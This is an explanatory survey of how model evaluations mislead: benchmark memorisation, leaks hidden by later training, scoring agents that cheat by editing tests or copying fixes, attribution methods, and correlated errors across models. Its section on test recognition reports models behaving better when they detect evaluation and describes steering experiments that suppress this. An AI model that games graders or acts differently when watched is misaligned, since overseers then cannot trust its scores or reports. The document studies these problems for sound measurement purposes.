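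Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the result and considered two explanations. Qwen might have memorised the test, or it might be so good at mathematics that even bad training helped. To test for memorisation, they gave the models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models wrote the rest word for word. The table gives the percentage of problems completed exactly.

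| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, but to only 2.0% of the truncated problems from LiveMathBench, which came out after the model. Qwen's training data had clearly included much of MATH-500. This alone doesn't show that memorisation caused the gains from random rewards.

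To rule out memorised answers, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems of 1 to 20 steps from random numbers. Because the answers are often long decimals, they replaced the reward of 1 or 0 with a value between 0 and 1 that depends on how close the model's answer is to the correct one. They trained on 700 problems of a given length and tested on another 300. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and with reversed rewards, performance collapsed.

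The experiment shows that random rewards don't improve Qwen's mathematics in general. It also makes strong ability alone an unlikely explanation, because Qwen learned more from correct rewards than Llama did but still didn't reliably improve with random ones. However, besides being unseen, the new problems require long calculations instead of the competition reasoning in MATH-500, and they use a different kind of reward. The experiment therefore can't show that random rewards would also fail on a clean set of competition problems that Qwen could already mostly solve.

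Qwen's base models had never learned the standard chat format, so they scored much lower on MATH-500 when the prompt used it. Reinforcement learning taught them to handle the format, so part of the apparent gain only brought them back to what they could already score without the chat format.

### Clipping and entropy

To explain how random rewards could bring out memorised answers, Wu and colleagues built on an argument by Shao and colleagues about clipping, a rule that limits how far each update can change a token's probability. With the usual setting, the new probability must stay between 0.8 and 1.2 times the old one. A token with a probability of 0.5 can move only between 0.4 and 0.6. A token at 0.85 would have an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops it from rising. Under random rewards, tokens that are already likely should therefore tend to become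 even more likely. Most tokens in a memorised solution are already likely, so this would strengthen the solution.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested this by turning clipping off. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, so the gain does not require clipping. Clipping also affected at most 0.2% of tokens at any point in training.

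Chen and colleagues support this with a calculation in which the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The calculation is less convincing than the experiment, because under random rewards the ordinary signal points in random directions and largely cancels out over many updates, while a small bias adds up.

They also examined entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers. Some researchers had proposed that training helps by lowering entropy, which concentrates probability on the answers the model already rates most likely. During random-reward training, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, yet accuracy could improve in both cases. On harder AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without clearly improving. Lower entropy therefore cannot fully explain the gains, and it can do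 harm when the answers the model rates most likely are wrong.

Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a model that already gets most problems right. Suppose that n of 16 attempts are right. With correct rewards, the right attempts would together receive n × (16 − n) / 16 points above the group average, before dividing by the group's standard deviation. That is 4 points if 8 attempts are right and 1.75 if 14 are. With random rewards, the right attempts lose all of this advantage on average. The loss also varies less between groups for the stronger model, with a standard deviation of 0.66 points if 14 attempts are right and 1 point if 8 are. This can explain why training was smoother for models that started at about 70% accuracy than for those near 50%.

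It doesn't explain why accuracy rose. The average loss equals the whole correct signal for any n, so random rewards don't, on average, push the model toward right answers more than wrong ones. Chen and colleagues show that a stronger model loses more through unrewarded right answers than through rewarded wrong ones, but this doesn't create a net push.

### Whether memory is necessary for the gain

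Chen and colleagues argue that contamination does not account for the gains. They point to a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random-reward training without clipping, before the training broke down at around step 150. The model also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose training data may also have included the test, did not make similar gains.

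If the smaller Qwen was contaminated, its failure shows that contamination is not enough to produce the gain. But the Llama model's success can't show that contamination is unnecessary, because Chen and colleagues say that both its base model and its teacher are also contaminated on MATH-500. To show that clearly, a model would have to improve on a test it cannot have seen.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside the model. They compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on misleading rewards. They first measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. During training with wrong rewards, Qwen's perplexity fell on the answers to MATH-500 problems but rose on the full text of problem and answer. In Llama, both rose. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's perplexity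 stayed high. These results are what we would expect if training had strengthened a link from particular problems to stored answers while making the model worse at predicting text in general.

To locate this link, Yan and colleagues copied internal values from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and checked whether the original then gave the right answers. Values from layers 18 to 20 worked well, but those from layer 21 were much less effective. The feed-forward parts of the layers, which are thought to store facts, mattered more than the attention parts. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a memorised answer and that the later layers adapt to it. They could also strengthen or weaken the effect by scaling the activity of particular neurons in these layers. Llama showed no such pattern.

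These experiments show where the gain arises, but Yan and colleagues partly assumed that it came from memory. They treated every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterward as leaked. The model may have got some of those right by luck, or because it had learned to present its answer properly. On LiveMathBench, where memory can't help, the model also got a few more questions right after training. These were the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, and Yan and colleagues attribute this improvement to format.

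Memorisation is still the best explanation for most of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, since the model can recite the test and random rewards did not reliably help on new problems. Nobody has shown that it explains the gains of other models, and according to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and others found in 2025 that random rewards do not consistently improve reasoning. Researchers could settle this by training one model with MATH-500 in its data and an otherwise identical one without it, then giving both random rewards. Olmo 3 would be a suitable starting point because its training data are public and its developers have released a set of practice problems that excludes anything the base model was trained on.

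### Leaks that later training hides

Reinforcement learning also makes leaks harder to detect. Most detection methods rely on models being more confident about text they have seen. Wang and colleagues tested ten of these methods on the half-leaked benchmarks described above. They measured how often each method gave a higher score to a random leaked question than to a random unleaked one, so guessing would give 50%. The best method reached 89% before reinforcement learning and 80% after a short period of training on clean data. A simpler method, which only measures how well the model predicts its own response to a question, fell from 75% to 61%. With longer training, several methods came close to guessing, even though the contaminated model still scored higher on the benchmarks than a clean one.

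Clipping seems to be responsible. When Wang and colleagues removed it from GRPO, the simpler method fell by 2 points instead of 14. Their explanation is that clipping changes how strongly the model learns from unusual solutions, which are more common for unseen questions, and that this brings the model's confidence on unseen questions closer to its confidence on seen ones.

Detection was even harder when the leaked questions were used in the final round of training. Most methods performed close to chance on the four reasoning models trained this way. The models' confidence had risen about as much on the unleaked half of each benchmark as on the leaked half, apparently because they had learned something from the solutions that carried over to similar questions. Comparing seen and unseen questions from one benchmark will therefore underestimate how much a leak raised a model's score. Comparing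 versions of the model trained with and without the leaked questions avoids this problem, but only the developer can do this when the training data are secret.

### Giving every model the same practice

When training on leaked questions improves a model's performance on similar ones, the effect is hard to distinguish from ordinary practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for unequal practice by training all models on the same task-like data before comparing them, which removed nearly all of the newer models' lead.

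The remedy works only if extra practice has diminishing returns. In the opening example, the new model led by 10 points, 8 of them because its familiarity was 1.5 and the old model's was 0.5. If extra practice raises both models to a familiarity of 2, the lead shrinks to the 2 points that come from skill. But if practice adds 1 to each model's familiarity, the lead stays at 10. The older models in the study gained far more from the practice than the newer ones, which suggests that the returns diminish.

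Equal practice won't remove an advantage from memorised answers, since the answers stay memorised afterward. It also makes the test measure how well a model can learn to do a task, while many users want to know how well it does the task without further training. Outsiders can't use equal practice, or Wang and Heckel's later version of it, on a model whose developer doesn't let them train it.

To measure the effect of this kind of data directly, Ettinger and colleagues trained one version of Olmo 3 with instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data and another without them, keeping the total amount of text the same. Including these data raised the overall average from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics average from 43.1 to 48.7. The experiment does not show how much of the 5.6-point gain in mathematics came from familiarity with the way tests ask questions and how much came from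 better reasoning. Developers now often add such data before they release a base model, so a comparison with an older base model trained without them will partly measure this choice.

Another result suggests that giving models the same kind of fine-tuning before testing can change how they compare. Ettinger and colleagues tested successive mixes of midtraining data, both right after midtraining and after the same kind of fine-tuning. The third mix beat the first by 1.0 point before fine-tuning but by only 0.1 afterward. The fifth mix beat the third by 2.4 points before and 2.0 afterward. Fine-tuning may have been able to produce the first improvement anyway, while most of the second lasted. However, the tests before and after fine-tuning were different, and a 1-point difference could be due to chance.

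The format of a model's answers can by itself determine its score. In one Olmo 3 experiment, the midtraining data included the special markers that separate turns in a chat. The model then produced these markers in its answers, the grading program could not read the answers, and the GSM8K score fell from 49.4% to zero. When ordinary text replaced the markers, the score was 46.0%. A developer who fixes such a problem can report a large gain even though the model is no better at mathematics.

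### Counting attempts in which the model cheated

Cheating means getting credit for a task in a way its designers did not allow. A programming agent might, for example, edit the tests that check its work, or copy the official fix from a later version of the project. Unlike memorisation, which happens during training, cheating happens during the test, so evaluators can often find it by reading the record of what the agent did. They then have to decide how to score the attempt.

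The choice can greatly affect a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at each of three task lengths.

| Length of task | Honest successes | Cheating | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 hours | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 8 | 8 |

If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds in exactly half of the 4-hour attempts, so its time horizon is 4 hours. If the evaluator excludes attempts with cheating, the success rates for 4 and 16 hours become 56% and 33%. A straight line between these two points, with task length on a logarithmic scale, gives a time horizon of about 5.7 hours. If cheating counts as success, the model succeeds in 60% of the 16-hour attempts, and its time horizon is longer than any task in the test.

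Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures gives a cautious estimate of ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding these attempts assumes that the model would have succeeded on them as often as on other tasks of the same length, which probably overestimates its ability if models cheat mainly when they are stuck. Counting them as successes measures how often the model can satisfy the grader, which is weak evidence of its ability to do the work. The estimates differ most for long tasks, where honest success is rare and there are many opportunities to cheat.

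A better approach is to close the loophole and repeat the tasks. The drop then shows how much the cheating had raised the score, unless the change also made the tasks harder. Cutting off the internet, for example, stops an agent from downloading a solution, but it also stops the agent from reading documentation that a human programmer would use. And evaluators can close only the loopholes they know about.

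Faulty graders cause the opposite error by rejecting correct work. Suppose a programming task doesn't specify a name for a new function, but the hidden tests accept only one. An honest agent will usually fail, while one that remembers the official solution will pass, so a higher score on such a task is evidence of memory. Correcting or removing faulty tasks, as Dan and colleagues did for SWE-Bench Pro V2, raises the average score and can also reduce the advantage of models that have seen the answers.

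## Attribution inside a model

Comparisons between models can show that scores depend on memory or practice, but they can't explain why one model gave a particular answer. To explain that, researchers divide credit for a single model's output among the features of the input, the examples in its training data or the parts of its network. Correlation complicates all three approaches. Two features may always vary together, several training examples may contain nearly the same text, and one part of a network may take over when another is missing.

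### Credit for input features

Suppose a bank's model calculates a risk score from an applicant's income, age and debts. Feature attribution splits the difference between this applicant's score and the average score into a contribution from each feature. A popular software package, SHAP, does this with Shapley values, which average each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could become known. But the model can't run with a feature missing, so the analyst must fill in values for the unknown features. These values can come from applicants who match on the known features, which preserves the correlations in the data, or from all applicants, which breaks the correlations between known and unknown features.

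The choice can decide whether a feature gets any credit. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a model whose output is x₁. In the data, a second feature, x₂, always equals x₁, but the model doesn't use it. Both features equal 1 in half of the cases and 0 in the rest, so the average output is 0.5. When both equal 1, the output is 1, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features. The table gives the expected output for each set of known features.

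| Known features | Correlation respected | Correlation broken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If the analyst preserves the correlation, learning x₂ first raises the expected output by 0.5, because x₁ must then also equal 1. Learning x₂ second adds nothing, so its average contribution is 0.25. The same is true of x₁, so the two features share the credit equally. If the analyst breaks the correlation, x₂ adds nothing in either order and x₁ receives the full 0.5.

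Janzing and colleagues argue for breaking the correlation, because a program's inputs cause its output and can be set separately, however the two features are linked in the world. Changing x₂ alone would not change this model's output. Respecting the correlation instead measures how well a feature predicts the output, and here x₂ predicts it perfectly.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that both questions can be useful. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then changed each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values, one after another. Predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from the method that breaks correlations. An applicant who wants a different decision from this particular model therefore needs that method.

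The other method, attribution that accounts for correlations, did better in a simulation of cancer research. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes, chose 40 at random, and made a patient's simulated response to a drug depend on those 40. They fitted a regression that tends to select one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The method found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes that the regression had left out. This is useful to a biologist deciding which genes to test next, who wants to learn about the disease more than about the regression.

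Credit for an unused feature can also reveal a proxy. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When their attribution method accounted for correlations between features, body mass index received credit even though the model never used it. A bank could likewise discover that its model depends indirectly on a characteristic it deliberately left out. The credit alone would not prove unfair treatment, since it would also appear if the characteristic were merely correlated with a legitimate feature.

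Breaking correlations has its own drawback, because it runs the model on inputs that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0. A second model that outputs the average of x₁ and x₂ gives the same answers as the first on all real data, but breaking the correlation now gives each feature an attribution of 0.25. The attribution correctly describes how the two models differ, but that difference would matter only if x₁ and x₂ took different values.

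Some methods avoid the all-or-nothing choice between breaking the correlation and respecting it. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) assigns credit according to why the features are correlated. The result is the same as breaking the correlation if a common cause makes the features agree, and the same as respecting it if each feature influences the other. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) recommends giving credit to groups of correlated features instead of single ones. In the example, x₁ and x₂ would receive a combined 0.5, which is correct whether the correlation is broken or respected but doesn't show which feature the model uses.

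### What the impossibility result proves

Even when features are uncorrelated, a user may not be able to tell from an attribution what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, a set of comparison cases. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the actual input.

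Suppose a loan score depends only on income, the applicant earns 40,000, and the baseline income is 60,000. Completeness then requires income's attribution to equal the score at 40,000 minus the score at 60,000.

| Model | Score at 40,000 | Score at 45,000 | Score at 60,000 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 55 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 45 | 50 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 55 | 70 | −20 |

Models A and B have the same attribution, but earning slightly more would help the applicant under A and hurt them under B. A small raise has the same effect under A and C, but their attributions differ. The attribution compares the applicant with a distant baseline, while the applicant wants to know about small changes.

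The theorem makes two main assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The model must also come from a class flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size can. Then, for any attribution value and any behaviour near the input, some model in the class has both. Suppose a user wants to tell from the attribution whether the output rises or falls with a feature. For any rule the user adopts, the worst-case chance of correctly identifying a rising model and the worst-case chance of correctly identifying a falling one add up to at most 100%, a total that tossing a coin also achieves.

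This describes the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often attributions mislead in practice. They don't mislead for linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for one simple family of curves, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether attributions revealed the direction of a feature's effect or whether the feature had much effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Methods that use only small changes around the input, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images.

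The reliable alternative is to change the input many times and record what the model does. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in ten features moves the output by more than 1%. The test would raise no false alarms and detect over 90% of real effects. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method is practical for checking a specific suspicion, such as a watermark on an X-ray, but not for searching a whole image.

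### Breaking a correlation in the test data

Analysts who suspect a particular spurious pattern can build a test in which it no longer predicts the answer. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made such a test by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water or land. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds were on water and 95% of landbirds were on land, so a network could classify most training images correctly from the background alone. In the test images, each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds.

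A network trained in the usual way averaged 97.3% accuracy, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The low score barely affects the average because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images were waterbirds on land, and getting 40% of such a small group wrong would lower the average by about half a point.

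They compared this with group training, which repeatedly concentrates on the group with the highest error. They also tried to stop the network from fitting its training images perfectly, either by strongly penalizing large parameter values or by ending training early. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Settings | Usual training, average | Usual training, worst group | Group training, average | Group training, worst group |
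|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Early end | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

With usual training, the strong penalty lowered the average by less than 2 points but the worst group by almost 39. A benchmark that reported only the average would have missed nearly all of the worst group's drop. Some of the gap could arise because the network saw few examples of the rare groups, rather than because it relied on the background. But group training reached 84.6% with the same images, so the rare groups were not too hard or too small to learn.

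Both the test and the remedy require someone to suspect the pattern beforehand, but their label for it can be inexact. In a similar dataset of celebrity faces, hair colour was correlated with gender. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant labels, such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9% with these labels, 86.7% with the gender label and 37.8% with standard training.

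A good result also applies only to the change that was tested. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare groups of the bird dataset, and worst-group accuracy fell noticeably for most existing methods. Models trained with those methods had learned to handle unusual backgrounds for some species but not for others.

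### Tracing behaviour to training examples

The most direct way to measure the effect of a training example is to train the model again without it. This is too expensive to repeat for millions of examples, so researchers estimate the result. An influence function asks how the output would change if the example counted slightly less in training. It then assumes that removing the example completely would have a proportionally larger effect:

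predicted output = original output − sum of the influences of the removed examples

If three examples have influences of −0.02, −0.01 and 0.005 on the loss for some sentence, removing all three should raise the loss by 0.025. For simple models such as linear regression, a formula gives the influences, and these predictions are very accurate. Most methods for neural networks have to approximate the formula.

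To build a datamodel, researchers train many models on random subsets of the training data, then fit a regression that predicts a model's output from which examples were in its subset. Each example's coefficient estimates its effect on the output. TRAK estimates similar effects with less computation, using the gradients of a few trained models. These gradients describe how small changes to a model's parameters would change its output.

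### Near-duplicates

These methods can underestimate the effect of a text that appears several times. Suppose a model's loss on a sentence is 1 if its training data contain at least one of five copies of the sentence, and 3 if they contain none. Removing one copy changes nothing, because four remain, but removing all five raises the loss by 2. In training sets that include each copy with probability one half, a given copy matters only when the other four are absent, which happens one time in 16. Its average effect is therefore 2/16, or 0.125. A datamodel fitted to these sets would predict that removing all five raises the loss by about 0.6, less than a third of the true effect.

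Shapley values would give each of the five copies 0.4, because each comes first in a fifth of the possible orders. These shares add up to the correct total of 2, but as with the joint gain from better data and a better algorithm, a copy's share is not the effect of removing it.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured this on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of the model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-answer pairs. Of the pairs, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 came from 100 questions that each appeared five times, once with the true answer and four times with one token of the answer replaced. For each pair, they compared the average loss of the copies trained on it with that of the copies not trained on it.

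| Records | Effect of the record on its own loss | Similarity of the model's answer to the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | 1.410 | 0.070 |
| With near-duplicates | 0.495 | 0.363 |

When a record had near-duplicates, its measured effect fell to about a third, even though the models reproduced its answer about five times as well. A developer who judged memorisation by the effect of removing single records would therefore have overlooked the texts the models reproduced best.

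The problem is visible in the other records' effects. For unique records, the most influential record had on average 9.1 times the effect of the next one, compared with only 1.3 times for records with near-duplicates. In a separate experiment on real photographs, Meeus and colleagues looked for low ratios and found near-duplicates that nobody had planted.

Training sentences can be redundant even when none are copies, since a model can learn a grammatical rule from thousands of different sentences without needing any particular one. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how a small language model learns grammar, warns that influence functions may miss such groups. To check its results, the study trained 270 models with different groups of sentences removed. According to *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), adding up individual scores can lose the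 joint effects of groups, because models that respond differently to combinations of data can have identical individual scores.

### Predicted and actual retraining

To test an attribution method, researchers choose random subsets of the training data, use the method to predict the output of a model trained on each, and train those models. The usual measure, the linear datamodeling score, is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs.

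*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports the best results. Its method calculates influences exactly by working backward through every step of the training run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) tests the same method on models trained from scratch, with mixed results. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) tests a different method by fine-tuning 100 models on random halves of a dataset. The table covers the language models in all three papers.

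| Work | Model and training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, instruction tuning | 0.97 |
| *MathaMAGICal* | 152 million parameters, 100-step stretches of training | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| *MathaMAGICal* | 86 million parameters, full training run | 0.17 to 0.22 |
| *Bayesian Influence Functions* | Pythia, 14 million parameters, fine-tuning | 0.11 |

On Gemma-2B, the older methods that Ilyas and Engstrom tried were no better than guessing. The low score on Pythia was the best result from a wide search over settings. *MathaMAGICal* suggests that training length matters more than model size. Influences describe the effects of tiny changes, which can grow over a long run in ways that a linear approximation doesn't capture. In the full run, the calculation overflowed until the researchers limited the values.

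Even the score of 0.97 applies only to retraining with the same random starting values and data order, which Ilyas and Engstrom kept fixed. Their method therefore predicts how this particular model would have turned out without certain examples, but a developer deciding what to leave out of the next model needs the average effect over new training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, scores that predicted retraining along the original path did not carry over to runs with other random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. Ilyas and Engstrom propose averaging over several seeds, but this multiplies the computation needed for a method that already has to work back through training for each prediction. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to reduce that computation by estimating influences on many predictions together.

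Ilyas and Engstrom also removed only a random 1% of the data at a time. If a text has five copies, the chance of removing all five at once is about one in ten billion. A method could therefore score very well on this test and still miss the effect of duplicates.

Low scores can come from noise in the retrained models rather than from a bad method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, describe how the noise lowers the ordinary correlation:

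measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of models trained on each subset, and λ is the variance due to random training differences divided by the variance due to the data. For an image classifier, λ was 3.43, so a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one model per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2, λ was 0.39, so a perfect method would score 0.85 with one model per subset. If Pythia's noise was similar to GPT-2's, correcting for it would raise the score of 0.11 only to about 0.13.

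Another explanation is that influence functions estimate something other than the effect of retraining. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Bae and colleagues, who measured the effect of removing an example while discouraging the model from changing its other predictions. Influence functions matched this measure better than they matched ordinary retraining. They may therefore be more useful for explaining what a model has learned than for predicting what it would have learned from other data.

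Many users of these methods want only a list of the examples behind an answer. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) checked such lists for three influence methods by retraining models like GPT-2 with controlled changes to their data. The models had to learn grammatical patterns or facts. On average, the examples ranked as influential were relevant, but some did not contain the pattern or fact in question, and their share varied with the setting. Searching only for examples that contain a fact would therefore miss some of what helped the model learn it.

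### Removing parts of the network

Researchers can also investigate which parts of the network produce a behaviour. In an ablation, they switch off one part, such as a layer, and run the model again without further training. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on that part in some way. If nothing changes, the part may still have contributed to the behaviour in the intact model, because later parts respond to the output of earlier ones and may compensate for the loss.

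Suppose part A of a network adds 4 points to the right answer's score, and a later part B makes up any shortfall below 4. Removing A alone doesn't change the score, because B then adds the 4 points. Removing B alone doesn't change it either, because A already adds all 4. Removing both lowers the score by 4. Ablating only one part at a time would therefore suggest, wrongly, that neither part matters.

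An analyst can measure A's direct contribution by removing A while holding B at its original value of zero, which lowers the score by 4. This figure describes how the intact network produced its answer. Removing A and letting B respond leaves the score unchanged, which matters to a developer who hopes to disable a behaviour by removing A. Researchers can test whether a part is sufficient, rather than necessary, by copying its values into another model, as Yan and colleagues did when they looked for memorised answers in Qwen.

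The result also depends on what replaces the removed part. Setting its output to zero may create a combination of values that never occurred in training, so the answer may change only because the network is disrupted. Researchers can instead use the part's average output or its output on a different prompt. As with unknown input features, they can choose a replacement that fits the rest of the network's state or one that breaks its usual correlations.

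### When a model recognises a test

A safety test is meant to predict how a model will behave in use, but the model may behave better because it recognises the test. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 80% when it does not. If it recognises three quarters of the test cases, its score is 0.75 × 98% + 0.25 × 80%, or 93.5%. But it would refuse only 80% of harmful user requests that don't look like a test.

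To measure how recognizing a test affects a model's behavior, researchers try to change the recognition while keeping the prompt the same. Simply comparing cases where the model mentions being tested with the rest would not isolate the effect, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also be the most extreme, and a model might refuse those anyway. Researchers instead find a pattern in the model's internal values that is associated with being tested, for example by comparing those values on test prompts and ordinary prompts. Adding or subtracting this pattern, called a steering vector, while the model runs can strengthen or weaken the recognition.

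*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* tests the method on a model whose behaviour is known both under evaluation and in ordinary use. The researchers trained the model on documents saying that it adds type hints, which are notes on the kinds of data a program uses, only when someone is evaluating it. When they suppressed its awareness of the evaluation with a steering vector, it wrote code as it would in ordinary use. The method can therefore work, at least for a harmless habit that the researchers trained into the model.

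In models without such training, recognising a test doesn't always lead to safer behaviour. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered open models to be more or less aware of being tested. With more awareness, they complied more often with harmful hypothetical tasks, perhaps because nothing real seemed to be at stake. On tasks with real data, more awareness increased harmful compliance in some models, while less awareness doubled it in Qwen3. Applying the same correction for test awareness to every model would therefore make some models' scores less accurate.

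Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The LessWrong post *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* quotes the model's system card, Anthropic's published account of its tests. Anthropic suppressed internal representations related to evaluation awareness and repeated a range of behavioural tests. It found "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", especially in cooperating with harmful operator instructions and helping with misuse. Because this compares the same model with and without the suppression, it is better evidence that evaluation awareness affects behaviour than a correlation across prompts.

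Some of such an increase may come from steering itself rather than from the loss of awareness, because any strong push on a model's internal values can disrupt its training to refuse. Researchers can check this by applying control directions, which are random patterns or patterns for unrelated concepts, at the same strength. Suppose harmful compliance is 4% normally, 10% with awareness suppressed and 8% with a random pattern. Then only 2 of the 6 added percentage points are specific to the awareness pattern.

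Even those 2 points may not all come from awareness. Test prompts contain more harmful requests than ordinary prompts do, so a pattern found by comparing the two may also represent harmfulness. Subtracting it could make the model less likely to recognise harmful requests, in real use as well as in tests. Researchers can reduce this problem by using the same requests in both sets of prompts and varying only the signs of a test. They can also check whether the steered model still recognises harmful requests when asked to classify them.

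The measured increase could also be too small. If other parts of the network still carry information that this is a test, the model may keep behaving well because of it, just as part B compensated for part A. One check is to ask the steered model whether it is being tested, though a model can recognise a test without reporting it. A more demanding check is to train a simple classifier on the values in later layers to distinguish tests from ordinary use. If the classifier still succeeds after steering, the information is still available to the model.

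## Errors that models share

Attribution inside a model explains how one model behaves, but many systems combine several models, for example by having them vote. Suppose three models each answer 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right 89.6% of the time. If all three fail on the same questions, the vote will be right only 80% of the time. The models' average score is 80% in both cases, so a developer can't tell from it whether voting will help.

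The result of a vote among models depends on how much of each model's error comes from a common factor, such as a misconception in web text that every developer uses for training. We can see this common part by comparing the errors of several models on the same questions, since testing a single model reveals only its total error.

### The variance floor

Suppose that N models estimate the same quantity, each model's error has a variance of σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

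[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Adding models shrinks the second term toward zero but leaves the first unchanged, so when ρ is positive, the variance cannot fall below ρσ², however many models we average.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, estimated this floor for language models that trade a stock. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between the stock's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's orders over five samples per scenario, regressed the averages on the price gap, and kept the residuals. The variance of a single model's residual was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. An average of seven such models has a variance of

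0.010 + 0.011/7 = 0.0116

If the residuals were independent, the figure would be 0.003. Even an unlimited number of these models would do only slightly better than two independent ones.

A common exposure can help or harm, depending on the information the models receive. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that prices followed the true value more closely when copies of one language model replaced traders who bought and sold at random. They then gave every copy the same commentary, which falsely claimed that the stated value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Under neutral commentary, every order from Claude Sonnet 4.6 pushed the price toward the true value, but under false commentary only 42% did. Each market contained copies of a single model, so the experiment doesn't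 show whether a mixture of models would fail together.

### Leaving out shared successes

Two models that are each 90% accurate must agree on at least 80% of questions, even if their errors have nothing in common. To exclude agreement on correct answers, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It uses published answers from two leaderboards.

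| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both err | Agreement from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The random rate is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while Helm's have four. The most surprising pair was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, which gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

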